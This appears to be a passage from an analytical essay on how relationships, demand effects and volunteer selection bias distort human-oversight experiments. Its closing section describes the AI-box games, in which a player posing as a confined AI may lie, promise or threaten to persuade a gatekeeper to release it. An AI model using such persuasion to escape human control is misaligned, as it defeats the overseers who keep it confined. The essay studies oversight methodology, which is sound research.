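A few personal details doubled the average gift between people who had never spoken. Bohnet and Frey also mention work by Bolton and co-authors, which found that anonymity from the experimenter mattered little and that differences in the written instructions explained most of the variation between dictator-game studies. Under either explanation, small procedural choices seem to matter a good deal in this game. An oversight study that pairs strangers by anonymous text may therefore get different results from one that introduces them on a video call, even if the participants make the same arguments.

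### Separating affection from expected repayment

In ordinary life, it is hard to tell whether people are generous to friends because they like them or because they expect to see them again. In *Directed Altruism and Enforced Reciprocity in Social Networks*, Leider, Möbius and colleagues (2009) separated these motives by mapping real friendships among Harvard undergraduates and then controlling who would learn about each gift.

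To map friendships, the experimenters asked students to list ten friends and paid them a small amount when the listings matched, which discouraged students from inventing friendships. Months later, each decision-maker played dictator games with an unnamed student from the same dormitory and with five named students, ranging from a direct friend to a distant stranger. Every decision-maker chose under two conditions. In the open condition, both players learned which decision the experimenters had carried out. In the secret condition, neither did, so a friend couldn't return the favour.

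In simplified form, let x be the amount given. The extra generosity that comes from affection, which Leider and colleagues call directed altruism, is

x(friend, secret) − x(stranger, secret)

and the extra that comes from expecting future dealings with a friend is

[x(friend, open) − x(friend, secret)] − [x(stranger, open) − x(stranger, secret)]

The second formula includes a subtraction because people give more to everyone when their choice is open, so only the additional increase for friends can be due to the friendship. The actual estimates come from regressions that also account for differences such as each decision-maker's general generosity.

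Each decision-maker had 50 tokens to divide. In one game, a token was worth 10 cents to the giver and 30 cents to the recipient, so giving increased the total payout. When their choices were secret, students passed an average of 19 tokens to a direct friend and 12 to someone four steps away in the network. Leider and colleagues express the effects as a share of the average gift to an unnamed student, about 17 tokens. Affection added 52%, and the prospect of future dealings added another 24%.

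The researchers checked the result with a different game. Each student received $45 and named the highest price they would pay for a partner to receive $30. The computer drew a random price, and the trade went ahead at that price only if it was no higher than the student's limit. This rule is incentive-compatible because naming a false limit could only lead to a trade the student didn't want or block one they did. When their choices were secret, students would pay an average of $12.77 for a direct friend and $7.09 for a distant student. Affection was again the larger of the two effects.

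When a token was worth 30 cents to the giver and only 10 to the recipient, students still favoured their friends in secret, but making the choice open no longer produced an extra gain for friends. This suggests that people give more to friends who will find out because they expect repayment. A wish to look generous would be a reason to give at any exchange rate, but a favour that costs 30 cents and delivers 10 is a bad trade for both sides if the friend has to repay it. Openness also had a larger effect between people with more friends in common, perhaps because a friend who fails to repay may lose several friendships. The effect tended to be weaker among students closer to graduation, who had less time left together, although that difference was not always significant.

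If these proportions held for gatekeepers, hiding a decision from the friend who asked would remove about a third of the friendship's influence (24 parts out of 76). The rest would remain, because the gatekeeper would still want the friend to be happy. I think that fraction is a rough guide at best, because it comes from students dividing small sums.

In *Proportion offered in the dictator and ultimatum games decreases with amount and social distance*, Bechler, Green and Myerson varied the stakes and social distance over a wide range. People offered a smaller share when the sum was larger and when the other person was more socially distant. For the ultimatum game, the effect of stakes differs from Larney and colleagues' meta-analysis, which found a near-zero effect.

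### Trust, and how well friends know each other

A person being generous knows how much they are giving up, while a person trusting someone takes a risk because the outcome depends on what the other person does next. When someone promises a gatekeeper that a request is harmless, the gatekeeper's decision is closer to trust than to generosity.

In *Measuring Trust* (2000), Glaeser, Laibson and colleagues studied trust between Harvard students who varied in how well they knew each other. Each pair first answered questions together about how long they had known each other and which friends they shared, then separated. One student received $15 and could send any part of it to the other. The experimenters doubled the amount sent, and the recipient decided how much to return. The experiment measured trust by the amount sent and trustworthiness by the share returned.

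Pairs who had known each other longer sent more money and returned a larger share. An increase of one standard deviation in the time since they first met was associated with 80 cents more sent and an increase of about 5 percentage points in the share returned. The result for the share returned was statistically significant at the usual 5% level, but the result for the amount sent was significant only at 10%. Pairs with more friends in common also tended to send and return more, but this was not significant.

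There are two reasons to be careful with these figures. First, senders passed on $12.41 on average, and 71% of them sent the full $15, so acquaintance had little room to increase trust. Players who know each other's identity cooperate much more than anonymous ones, so Glaeser and colleagues had expected this problem and had cut the multiplier from three to two to reduce it. Second, the pairing was not random. Students who arrived together could play together, because random pairing would have produced almost no pairs of acquaintances. People who bring a friend to an experiment may differ from people who come alone, and the friend they bring is probably one they already trust.

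Before the game in the same study, students answered twelve sets of questions about trust, including the standard survey question on whether "most people can be trusted". Ten of the twelve sets had no significant relation to how much money the student then sent. The other two were specifically about strangers, and they predicted trust only between strangers. Researchers who ask people how much they trust an AI system, but never observe what those people let it do, may likewise collect answers that don't predict behaviour.

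Knowing someone seems to increase trust but only partly improve its accuracy. In an earlier version of their paper on the Harvard network, Leider and colleagues report that students correctly expected their friends to favour them, but did not consider how generous each friend was towards people in general. A gatekeeper who did the same would trust a colleague's request because the colleague is a friend, and not because the colleague is careful.

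Generous students also had more generous friends than selfish students did. So a study that recruits pairs of friends will have more similar people in each pair than one that matches strangers, and this similarity may explain part of any difference in the results.

### Milgram's friends and relatives

Compliance means doing what someone asks, whether or not one agrees with it. Stanley Milgram ran the best-known experiments on it at Yale in 1961 and 1962. An experimenter told each participant, the "teacher", to give a "learner" increasingly strong electric shocks for wrong answers. The shocks were fake and the learner was acting. In the standard condition, the learner was a stranger who cried out from the next room, and 25 of 40 teachers (62.5%) continued to the maximum of 450 volts.

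Milgram also ran a condition, left out of his 1974 book, in which the learner was a friend or relative the participant had brought along. The experimenter secretly told the learner about the deception and coached them in how to react. Only 3 of 20 participants (15%) continued to the end.

With a sample this small, a result of 3 in 20 is compatible with a true rate of about 3% to 38%, but even 38% is well below the rate in the standard condition. Haslam, Loughnan and Perry (2014), in *Meta-Milgram*, pooled 21 of Milgram's conditions, with 740 participants, and estimated the effect of each feature while holding the others constant. The coefficient for a close relationship was −2.03 on the log-odds scale, which means that a close tie to the learner cut the odds of full obedience to roughly an eighth. However, only one condition had that feature, so the estimate depends on the same 20 people.

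Other factors may explain some of the difference. An untrained friend may have acted less convincingly than Milgram's regular learner, and a teacher may have doubted that a university would really injure someone's brother. Haslam and colleagues note that they have no data on how strongly participants believed in the shocks, and that recordings show the experimenter often departing from his script. Doubt about the shocks should usually make people more willing to press the switch, though, so it can't easily explain why so many refused.

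According to Experimental History's *the secret shock study*, every learner agreed to fool the friend acting as teacher, cried out as instructed and, if the shocks continued, fell silent as though unconscious or dead. Friendship led most teachers to defy the experimenter's order to hurt someone, but it did not stop any learner from deceiving a friend at the experimenter's request. The learners knew the shocks weren't real, however, and may have seen the deception as a harmless trick for science. An employee who helps to mislead a colleague because a manager says it is only a test would be in a similar position.

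### When the friend is the one asking

The teachers in Milgram's experiment were less likely to obey when they were close to the person who would suffer. But a gatekeeper may be close to the person making the request, and that friendship would make the gatekeeper more likely to comply.

In 2005, Jagatic, Johnson and colleagues tested whether Indiana University students were more likely to fall for phishing when the message appeared to come from a friend (*Social Phishing*, 2007). Phishing means tricking someone into giving up a password or other private information by pretending to be someone they trust. The researchers used public data from social network sites to find out who was friends with whom. They then sent students an email that appeared to come from a friend, with a link to a page that asked for their university password. A control group got the same message from an invented person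 with a university address. The university's login system checked the passwords, and the researchers never stored them.

Summation's blog post *social phishing … be very scared* (2007) reports that 349 of 487 students (72%) entered their password after getting a message from an apparent friend, compared with 15 of 94 (16%) who got it from a stranger. The page that asked for the password had a web address that clearly did not belong to the university, and some students returned and entered their password again after the page displayed an error message.

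This is stronger evidence than most laboratory results on compliance, because the students were protecting a real password and, like the staff in the lost-wallet study, didn't know they were in an experiment. Jagatic and colleagues chose students who had disclosed a lot about themselves online, rather than a random sample. That affects how far the percentages apply elsewhere more than it affects the comparison between them.

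Students probably entered their passwords because they thought a message from a friend was safe and stopped checking. This cause probably differs from the one in the Harvard games. Entering a password didn't seem to help the friend much or require any sacrifice, so affection and expected repayment can't explain much. The students relied on what they knew of the friend's character, which would have been reasonable if the friend had written the email. An AI agent that can send messages from a colleague's account could gain the same trust without having a relationship with anyone.

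Authority can have a similar effect. Jagatic and colleagues cite a study at the West Point military academy in which 80% of 400 cadets followed a link in a message from a fictitious colonel. Clicking a link is a smaller mistake than typing in a password, so the two figures aren't directly comparable.

Afterwards, the researchers invited everyone involved to comment anonymously on a website. No commenter admitted to having fallen for the message, and many wrote that they never would, though some spoke up for friends who had. If gatekeepers are asked whether they would resist a request from a colleague, their answers are therefore likely to be confident and unreliable.

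In *Social norms are enforced by friends*, Moisuc and Brauer (2019) found evidence that people are more willing to confront someone who behaves badly the closer they are to that person. They tested this against the opposite prediction, that people go easy on close friends because a confrontation may ruin the friendship. A close relationship may be able to survive a complaint that a new acquaintance would resent. This is some reason to doubt that gatekeepers who are friends with an AI's operator will always be lenient. It may not apply when they miss the problem, as the students at Indiana did because they could not see it or did not look.

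In the model of yielding, a relationship with the person asking belongs on the left and a relationship with the person at risk belongs on the right:

A + R(asker) > S + D + R(victim)

With the earlier numbers, a stranger's argument of 30 outweighs the gatekeeper's stake of 10 and duty of 15, so the gatekeeper gives in. If giving in would harm a friend whose welfare is worth 40 to the gatekeeper, the total against giving in rises from 25 to 65 and the gatekeeper refuses. A dangerous AI release would mostly harm people the gatekeeper has never met, but the person asking for it may be a coworker. That relationship would weaken the gatekeeper's resistance, and the gatekeeper would have no friendship with the likely victims to counter it.

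### Wanting to please the experimenter

Nearly every participant has some relationship with the experimenter, even if the two have only just met. A demand effect is a change in behaviour caused by participants' guesses about what the experimenter wants.

In 1962, the psychologist Martin Orne described how far participants will go to comply with an experimenter. He gave them about 2,000 sheets of additions, told them to start, took away their watches and said he would return eventually. He expected them to give up, but they were still working when he ended the session after five and a half hours. In another version, a card told participants to tear each finished sheet into at least 32 pieces and go on to the next. They kept going for hours, and many assumed that the task must have some purpose. Orne also noted that acquaintances asked why when he requested five push-ups as a favour, whereas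 people he asked to do them as part of an experiment asked where.

Orne's participants thought of themselves as helping with research, and that role made them unusually compliant. Milgram's results are consistent with this. In the four conditions where the experimenter left the room, 33% of participants gave the maximum shock, compared with 46% in the other conditions. The effect of his absence was clearer once Haslam and colleagues accounted for other features of the conditions.

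These studies demonstrate that people will do strange things for an experimenter, but they don't tell us how much demand effects distort an ordinary experiment. de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth (2018), in *Measuring and Bounding Experimenter Demand*, found a way to estimate it. They deliberately let some participants know that the researchers hoped for or expected a higher choice, and let others know the reverse. Suppose that average behaviour is x⁺ after the upward hint and x⁻ after the downward hint. If the unspoken pressure in a normal experiment is no stronger than these hints, behaviour without any pressure, x*, has to lie between them:

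x⁻ ≤ x* ≤ x⁺

Across 11 standard tasks, the bounds averaged 0.13 standard deviations, which de Quidt and colleagues take as a sign that typical demand effects are modest. If gatekeepers' willingness to refuse followed a normal distribution and half of them refused, a shift of 0.13 standard deviations toward refusal would raise that share to about 55%.

Some tasks were more sensitive. In one test with the dictator game, de Quidt and colleagues compared the same people's choices with and without a push to give more. Gifts rose by about half a standard deviation. An effect that size would raise refusals in the gatekeeper example from 50% to about 70%. Of 266 participants, 180 moved in the requested direction and 7 did the opposite. Demand effects can cancel out in an average when people respond in opposite directions, but too few did the opposite here to make much difference.

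I find the method convincing for the experiments it covers, but it assumes that a sentence in the instructions can create at least as much pressure as participants already feel, which is least likely to hold when they have close relationships with the people involved. The de Quidt, Haushofer and Roth experiments had around 19,000 participants, very few of whom could have known the researchers. Someone who takes part in a friend's study, or tests a model for a company they hope to work for, may feel more pressure than the instructions can create. The same may be true of players in the AI-box games who knew each other from one online community. In those cases the true answer could lie outside the bounds.

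It isn't always obvious which way the pressure pushes. One gatekeeper may give in to be helpful, thinking the experimenter wants to demonstrate how dangerous AI is, while another may hold out to look competent, thinking the point is to resist. Both would be responding more to the experimenter than to the AI.

### Weeks of conversation with a chatbot

Participants may also have a relationship with the AI. Most oversight experiments last one session and use an unfamiliar system, but a real overseer might work with the same assistant every day for a year. Researchers have begun to study longer contact by randomly assigning people to use different chatbots for several weeks.

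Fang and co-authors (2025), a team from the MIT Media Lab and OpenAI, followed 981 people for four weeks. They assigned each person to a text chatbot, a neutral voice version or a more expressive voice version, and to open-ended, personal or non-personal conversations. The chatbot version and type of conversation had fairly small and mixed effects on loneliness and emotional dependence. People who used the chatbot more each day were lonelier and more dependent on it by the end, whichever version they had. But participants decided for themselves how much to talk, so loneliness may have led to heavy use rather than the other way around.

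Kirk and co-authors (2025) adjusted a language model's internal activity to make it more relationship-seeking, like a companion, or less so, like an impersonal tool. They ran trials with more than 3,000 people, some of whom used the model for a month. Moderately relationship-seeking versions appealed to people most and created the most attachment. A month of use had no discernible benefit for psychological or social health, though people did come to see the relationship-seeking versions as more like a friend.

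A developer can therefore increase attachment by design, within limits, but the effect develops over weeks, so a single session would miss it. Neither trial tested whether attached users would approve more of an AI's requests, because participants weren't given the job of approving or refusing them. Glaeser and colleagues' experience with questionnaires is also a reason not to treat reported closeness as a measure of what people would allow.

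Of the four routes, knowledge of character seems the most important for an overseer who works with an AI every day. Someone who has seen an assistant handle 500 routine tasks correctly has good evidence about routine tasks and will probably check the next request less carefully. But that record is weak evidence about how the assistant will handle a rare and dangerous request. The developer may also have updated the model since, so the overseer may be relying on experience with an older version. Fear of social consequences should be weaker because an AI can't shun the overseer, although a companion-like chatbot that expresses disappointment might cause some of the same discomfort.

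## Who volunteers for experiments and how that shifts the result

Apart from the staff in the lost-wallet study and the students who got the phishing emails, nearly everyone in the experiments described so far had agreed to take part. People who agree may differ from people who don't, and a researcher who treats the volunteers' average as the whole population's makes an error called selection bias.

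### The size of the bias

Let Y be the outcome a person would have in the experiment, such as yielding to an AI's request. Let V be 1 for someone who takes part and 0 for someone who doesn't, so that the average of V is the participation rate, p. Then

volunteers' mean − population mean = Cov(V, Y) / p

Cov(V, Y) is the covariance of taking part with the outcome, which is the average of V × Y minus the product of the averages of V and Y. It is positive if people with high outcomes are more likely to take part, negative if they are less likely, and zero if taking part and the outcome are unrelated. V × Y is zero for everyone who stays away, so the volunteers' mean is the average of V × Y divided by p. Subtracting the population mean gives the formula, Cov(V, Y) / p.

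Suppose that a fifth of a population is easy to persuade and the rest is not. The numbers are invented.

| Group | Share of population | Chance of yielding | Chance of volunteering | Share of volunteers |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Easy to persuade | 20% | 50% | 10% | 56% |
| Hard to persuade | 80% | 5% | 2% | 44% |

The population's rate of yielding is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.8 × 0.05 = 14%. The participation rate is 0.2 × 0.1 + 0.8 × 0.02 = 3.6%, and the average of V × Y is 0.02 × 0.5 + 0.016 × 0.05 = 0.0108. The bias is therefore

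(0.0108 − 0.036 × 0.14) / 0.036 = 0.16

and the study finds a rate of 30%, more than twice the true one. If the two groups swapped their chances of volunteering, the study would find about 7%.

The bias depends on how many times more likely one group is to volunteer than the other, so a bigger sample doesn't reduce it. Recruiting ten times as many people in the same way would just give a more precise estimate of 30%. Advertising so widely that both groups volunteer twice as often wouldn't help either, because the covariance and the participation rate would both double.

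A very high participation rate does limit how much self-selection can distort the result, though. If 30% of participants yield, the population's rate could be anywhere from 1% to 97% when 3.6% of people take part, but only from 27% to 36% when 91% do, because fewer people are left unobserved.

### Are volunteers unusually generous?

Economists have worried that the people who volunteer for experiments may be kinder or more selfish than people in general. Levitt and List suggested in 2007 that people who like to cooperate and want approval might be the keenest to join, which would make the results overstate how kind people are. But most economics experiments pay, and payment might attract selfish people instead.

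To find out whether volunteers differ from other people, a researcher has to measure people who never volunteer. Cleave, Nikiforakis and Slonim (2010), in *Is There Selection Bias in Laboratory Experiments?*, did this with 1,173 students at the University of Melbourne. They ran a short, unannounced experiment in economics tutorials, and 98% of the students present took part. They also invited the same students to a laboratory experiment some months later. In class, 74% had said they were interested, but only 24% registered and 12% came.

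Some of the students had played a trust game in class, much like the one at Harvard, except that they could send only $0, $10 or $20. Those who later came to the laboratory had sent $6.13 on average, compared with $8.13 for everyone who played, and the difference was statistically significant. They had also returned less on average (22.8%, compared with 25.9%) and chosen slightly safer lotteries, but neither of those differences was significant.

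Cleave and colleagues put little weight on the result for money sent, because sending depends on willingness to take risks and beliefs about the other player as well as on generosity. This result may be the most relevant of the three for oversight, because if volunteers are less trusting than other people, experiments will make human overseers look stricter than they usually are. However, a later study of Swiss students found no such difference in trust, so the Melbourne result may not generalize.

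The Melbourne figures also illustrate how weak a link is enough to cause trouble. Another way to write the bias is

bias = r × s × √((1 − p) / p)

where r is the correlation between taking part and the outcome, and s is the standard deviation of the outcome. Of the 658 students who chose how much to send, 75 came to the laboratory, so p is 11.4%. The standard deviation among those 75 was about $7. A bias of −$2 then implies a correlation of only about −0.1. With the same correlation and 91% of students taking part, the bias would have been roughly 23 cents.

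*Do Lab Experiments Misrepresent Social Preferences?* (Falk, Meier and Zehnder, 2011) had a much larger sample. Students registering at the University of Zurich have to decide whether to give 5 francs to a fund for foreign students, 7 francs to a fund for needy students, both or neither. Falk and colleagues matched these decisions with the university's records of who took part in economics experiments. Of 16,666 students, 1,783 (11%) took part at least once. At their first registration, these students had given 8.45 francs on average, and the others 8.39.

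This null result is more convincing than the one from Melbourne because the sample was large enough to exclude all but small effects. A student whose donation was one standard deviation higher was at most 0.6 percentage points more likely to take part, and at most 0.4 points less likely. However, a 12-franc donation is a crude measure of character. Its correlation with giving in a laboratory dictator game was 0.29, so stronger selection on generosity itself could have gone partly unnoticed.

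### Truckers on a Saturday

Students are easy to study in class, but most overseers won't be students. In *Self-selection and variations in the laboratory measurement of other-regarding preferences*, Anderson, Burks and colleagues (2013) studied working adults by approaching trainee truck drivers on a Saturday in the middle of a two-week residential course. Anyone who declined had to spend the time in a break room, and 91% agreed to take part. For comparison, the researchers used posters to recruit 92 adults in a small Minnesota town and email to recruit 100 students.

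Everyone played a game in which two people started with $5 each and could send money to each other, and the experimenters doubled whatever they sent. Anderson and colleagues sorted the players into those who kept everything, those who repaid cooperation and those who gave no matter what the other person did. The mix was nearly the same among the truckers as among the townspeople. The truckers also scored slightly higher than the townspeople on a test of how much they wanted approval, the opposite of what Levitt and List's suggestion would lead us to expect.

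To check whether the 9% who had declined could have changed the result, the researchers assumed that all of them would have kept everything. Even then, truckers and townspeople didn't differ significantly (p = 0.10), though with only 92 townspeople the comparison could have missed a moderate difference. The two groups also differ in age, income and education, any of which might have hidden an effect of volunteering.

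This study and the one by Falk and colleagues both found that students differed more from other adults than volunteers did from non-volunteers. In the Minnesota town, 79% of the adults were willing to give up money to cooperate, compared with 63% of the students. In a second experiment, Falk and colleagues ran a trust game with 1,296 people in Zurich and found that students returned 15% less than other residents did. The gap mostly disappeared once they adjusted for age, marriage and other background differences. These results suggest that, at least for generosity, recruiting only students is more likely to skew a result than relying on volunteers.

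### What an email about money changed

Thiemann, Schulz and colleagues (2022), in *Selection into experiments*, tested whether the wording of an invitation affects who comes. They emailed first-year students at the University of St. Gallen in Switzerland an invitation to register for experiments, and randomly varied one sentence. Some students read that the studies produced valuable scientific insights, some that they could earn money, and some read both. A fourth group read that they would earn at least 10 francs. The researchers also measured 1,740 of the students in class, as Cleave and colleagues had done.

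Adding an offer of money to the email that appealed to science raised participation by about half, or 5 percentage points. Adding an appeal to science to the email that offered money made no detectable difference, and neither did the guaranteed minimum. The students who came because of the money seemed no different from the others in generosity, patience or any other trait that Thiemann and colleagues measured. An offer that makes every kind of person 50% more likely to come enlarges the sample without changing its bias. But only about 200 of the 1,740 students ever came to an experiment, around 50 for each version of the email, so the researchers could have detected only fairly large differences.

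Volunteers differed from the other students in one respect, scoring about a quarter of a standard deviation higher on the cognitive reflection test, which includes the bat-and-ball problem. Thiemann and colleagues consider this good for experimenters, because such participants understand the instructions and make fewer mistakes. It's less good for a study of whether people notice an AI's plausible errors, since volunteers may be better than average at noticing them.

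In the 2019 version of *Selection into Experiments*, Schulz, Sunde and colleagues concluded that more selfish students were more likely to take part, but by 2022 they called the evidence inconclusive. Students who gave more of their earnings to charity were clearly less likely to register, but the effect on who came was smaller and uncertain. Schulz and colleagues describe a study at Caltech by Snowberg and Yariv, in which laboratory participants were less generous and more willing to lie than other undergraduates, though the differences were small.

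### An advertisement for a prison study

In 1971, researchers at Stanford advertised in a newspaper for male students to take part in "a psychological study of prison life". They chose the 24 applicants who seemed most stable and randomly assigned them to be guards or prisoners in a mock prison. They stopped the planned two-week study after six days because some of the guards had become cruel. They concluded that a powerful situation can make normal people behave badly.

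Random assignment made the guards and prisoners alike at the start, so their roles probably caused the difference between them. But all of them had answered the same advertisement, and randomising within that group doesn't show how a man who ignored the advertisement would have behaved as a guard.

Carnahan and McFarland (2007), in *Let's Go Directly to Jail!*, tested who answers an advertisement like the Stanford Prison Experiment's. They placed a nearly identical one in student newspapers in Kentucky and Tennessee, offering $70 a day, and another that left out the words "of prison life". After screening, 30 men remained for the prison study and 61 for the other. The prison applicants scored higher on aggression, authoritarianism, narcissism, willingness to manipulate others and support for social hierarchy. They scored lower on empathy and altruism.

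The differences ranged from slight to about two-thirds of a point on a five-point scale, with aggression differing most. Predictions based on all seven traits matched 80% of the men to the right advertisement, but guessing "ordinary study" every time would have been right for 67%. Many of the prison applicants had unremarkable personalities and probably just wanted the money. Carnahan and McFarland also tested whether applicants might have exaggerated their toughness to seem suitable for a prison study. They asked other students to fill in the questionnaire as if applying to one study or the other, and the two groups' answers did not differ.

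Carnahan and McFarland never ran a mock prison, so their result doesn't establish that self-selection caused the cruelty at Stanford, but it does make the original conclusion about normal people less secure. They also point out that the Stanford participants averaged about 4.6 on a test of authoritarianism, compared with 3.8 for the 2,099 people on whom its designers developed it. This gap suggests that the participants were more authoritarian than most people, although the reference group dates from around 1950. Haslam, Reicher and Van Bavel offer a rival explanation in *Rethinking the Nature of Cruelty*, arguing that people in such roles are unlikely to become cruel unless leaders persuade them that cruelty serves a worthy cause.

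Real guards have also chosen their job, and an employer has chosen them. McFarland and Carnahan (2009), in *A situation's first powers are attracting volunteers and selecting participants*, argue that the Stanford study, as a model of how situations affect people, takes too little account of either choice. Reviewers who oversee AI also choose their job and are chosen for it. If a company wants to know how its own reviewers will behave, the population in the formula is the people who would take and keep that job, so even a perfectly random sample of the public could be the wrong one.

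### People who would rather not be asked

Lazear, Malmendier and Weber (2012) studied selection more directly by allowing participants to avoid a dictator game altogether, which significantly reduced sharing. Evidently, some people who share when they have to play would prefer to avoid the game.

The researchers then paid people to enter the sharing game, so anyone who stayed out was giving up money to avoid it. The total amount shared went up, but the people who entered shared less on average, because the payment attracted the least generous of those who had been staying out. In a hypothetical case, if one person would feel obliged to share $5 and another only $1, a $2 payment would attract only the second, because it exceeds what that person would give away.

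Gatekeeping experiments could show the same pattern. People who find it painful to say no may avoid an experiment in which a persuasive stranger will spend two hours asking them for something. If they don't volunteer, the remaining gatekeepers will seem firmer than the general population. A modest fee would bring in those who mind refusing only a little, but the most pliable people would still be missing. This is an inference from a sharing game, and the reverse could happen if the volunteers are mainly people who enjoy being persuaded. Opting in can also attract opposite types. Feess and Kerzenmacher (2023), in *Sorting of trustees*, note that voluntary cooperation games may appeal both to cooperative people and to those who want to exploit them, and that experiments have had mixed results.

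### When the reason for coming is the thing measured

These findings are compatible because the covariance in the formula is between taking part and one particular outcome, so the same volunteers can be typical in one respect and unusual in another. Students seem to join economics experiments because they want the money, have time and don't mind puzzles. Those reasons have little to do with generosity, and volunteers are about as generous as other students. They have more to do with cognitive reflection, on which volunteers do differ from other students.

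In the prison study, the advertisement described the setting, so it could attract people who liked the idea of it. In the sharing game, people knew the game was about sharing when they chose whether to enter. Carnahan and McFarland cite an earlier study in which thrill-seekers volunteered more than others for experiments that sounded exciting, but not for ones that sounded dull. Harrison, Lau and Rutström (2009) found that a higher guaranteed fee attracted a more cautious group of students, which makes sense because a guaranteed fee appeals most to people who dislike risk. Thiemann and colleagues found no such effect from their guaranteed 10 francs, so the effect may depend on the amount.

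An oversight experiment is therefore at greater risk of self-selection if its invitation reveals what it measures. "Take part in a two-hour decision study for $40" gives people little reason to volunteer or decline based on how persuadable they are. "Can an AI talk you into letting it out?" may attract people who are sure that it can't, as the self-chosen gatekeepers in the AI-box games were. Their confidence may not be justified, so it's hard to predict whether the study would overestimate or underestimate how often people yield.

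### Developers who wouldn't work without AI

The evaluation organisation METR ran into this problem in a trial of how much AI speeds up programming. Experienced open-source developers listed tasks they planned to do, and METR randomly decided for each task whether they could use AI. In the first trial, with data from February to June 2025, tasks took 19% longer with AI (95% confidence interval 2% to 39%). METR started a second trial in August 2025 with 10 of the original developers and 47 new ones. It came to regard the new results as unreliable, mainly because of which developers and tasks had dropped out of the sample (METR, 2026).

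| Developers | Change in time per task with AI | Confidence interval |
| --- | --- | --- |
| First trial | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Second trial, returning developers | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| Second trial, new developers | −4% | −15% to +9% |

By then many developers relied on AI agents and did not want to do half of their work without them. Some refused to join. Of those who joined, 30% to 50% told METR that they kept some tasks out of the trial because they didn't want to risk doing them without AI. One said they avoided tasks that AI could finish in 2 hours but that would otherwise take 20. AI helps most on tasks like these, so developers were leaving tasks out because of almost exactly what the trial was trying to measure.

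Random assignment can't repair this, because it happens after the developer has chosen which tasks to submit. Suppose, with invented numbers, that AI saves 10% of the time on seven tasks in ten and 60% on the other three, and that all tasks are equally long. The true average saving is 25%. If developers submit 90% of the first kind and 30% of the second, the average saving among submitted tasks is

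(0.63 × 10% + 0.09 × 60%) / 0.72 ≈ 16%

and a flawless randomised trial of those tasks would find 16%. A forum post, *Assessing heterogeneity in METR's late 2025 developer productivity experiment*, explains that METR seems to adjust for how long developers expected each task to take without AI. That makes the comparison of submitted tasks more precise, but it can't restore the missing ones.

Developers also left some assigned tasks unfinished. They did this more often when they had to work without AI, and one developer finished none of the tasks assigned without it. This is a more serious flaw because random assignment no longer ensures that the finished tasks in the two groups are comparable. If developers give up on the hardest tasks only when they have no AI, the tasks finished without AI will be easier than those finished with it, and AI will look less useful than it is.

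Lower pay probably contributed. METR had cut it from $150 an hour to $50, and a developer who dislikes working without AI might put up with it for $150 but not for $50. METR thinks that developers' rising expectations of AI were the main cause and lower pay a smaller one. It bases this on interviews and surveys, because pay and expectations both changed between the two trials and the trial results can't separate their effects. The pay cut also makes the trials harder to compare. The change from a slowdown to an apparent speed-up among returning developers could be due to better AI, different tasks or which 10 people agreed to come back.

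METR believes the true speed-up was probably larger than its estimates, and the direction of the selection supports that. The size of the gap is unknown, and developers' own reports of very large gains can't be used to measure it, because METR found such reports unreliable in the first trial.

A trial of human reviewers with and without an AI assistant could go wrong in the same way once reviewers are used to the assistant. One alternative METR is considering is to assign each developer to use AI for everything or for nothing. Developers would then have less reason to hold back particular tasks, but METR expects even more of those who dislike working without AI would refuse to join.

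## The AI-box games, in which a person is asked to keep an AI confined

The AI-box games are probably the best-known gatekeeping studies, and among the smallest. Eliezer Yudkowsky, a writer and researcher on AI risk, played the first one in 2002. He wanted to answer people who thought a dangerous AI would be harmless if it could only exchange text with a guard. The money involved, how well the players knew each other and how they came to volunteer all varied between the games, often at the same time, so the results are hard to interpret.

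### The rules

One player acts as the confined AI, and the other as a gatekeeper with the power and the right to release it. They type to each other in a private chat for at least two hours. The AI player wins only if the gatekeeper knowingly and voluntarily lets the AI out, so tricking the gatekeeper into typing the words that release it doesn't count. The AI player may lie, and may promise or threaten anything within the story, but may not offer anything real. The gatekeeper has to keep talking but may refuse for any reason or none, even by dropping out of character.

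Yudkowsky wrote most of these rules after the second game. For the first two games, the players agreed only on secrecy and the two-hour minimum.

Some of the rules make the gatekeeper's job harder than a real guard's. The gatekeeper may not consult friends, and if the gatekeeper asks for a week to think, the AI player can announce that the week has passed. But the job is also easier in some ways, because it lasts only an evening and the opponent is a human rather than an AI.

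The players may reveal only the outcome unless both agree to share more. Yudkowsky wanted to prevent onlookers from reading a transcript and deciding that they would have kept the AI confined.

### Yudkowsky's five games

Yudkowsky's page of rules lists only the first two games, both of which he won. He described three more in *Shut up and do the impossible!* (2008). People had begun to offer him thousands of dollars if he could talk them into releasing him, and he was tempted by the money. He won the first of these three, lost the next two and then stopped.

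| Game | Gatekeeper | Stake | Result |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | Nathan Russell | $10, paid to the gatekeeper for refusing | Released |
| 2 | David McFadzean | $20, paid to the gatekeeper for refusing | Released |
| 3 | Carl Shulman | Up to thousands of dollars, paid by the gatekeeper for releasing the AI | Released |
| 4 and 5 | Two others | As in game 3 | Refused both times |

Shulman later explained his loss in an online discussion. He had intended to be indifferent to the money because he wanted to see Yudkowsky's methods. He thought Yudkowsky could not beat anyone with a meaningful outside motive to win, whether money or status. In Shulman's view, winning their game had made Yudkowsky overconfident enough to accept the two games he then lost.

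If Shulman is right, the size of a bet can be a poor measure of what a gatekeeper personally has at stake. Yudkowsky had also checked that the high-stakes gatekeepers could afford to lose, which made it more likely that the money mattered little to them.

### What five games can prove

Yudkowsky designed the game to settle a dispute about whether an AI could talk a person into releasing it. His opponents said they couldn't imagine any words that would make them do so. One honest loss by such a person is enough to show that people can be persuaded by arguments they couldn't imagine beforehand.

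Five games are far too few to measure how often people release the AI, or to show that the stakes affect this. Two releases in two games are compatible with a true release rate from 16% to 100%, and one release in three games with a rate from 1% to 91%.

Fisher's exact test, which suits very small samples, gives the probability of a split this uneven if stakes made no difference. Suppose that three of the five games would have ended in release whatever the bet. There are ten equally likely ways to choose which two of the five were the low-stakes games. In three of the ten, both low-stakes games end in release, as they really did. In six, one does, and in the remaining one, neither does. The two-sided p-value adds the probability of the actual result to that of every result that is no more likely:

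p = 3/10 + 1/10 = 0.4

So a split at least this unusual would turn up by chance 40% of the time.

Shulman's account suggests moving him to the low-stakes group, since he intended not to care about the money. With that change, all three low-stakes gatekeepers released the AI and both high-stakes gatekeepers refused. Only one of the ten ways to distribute three releases among five games gives this split, so p = 0.1. Five games cannot produce a lower value, so they could not have reached the usual threshold of 0.05. Seven games, divided three and four, could have.

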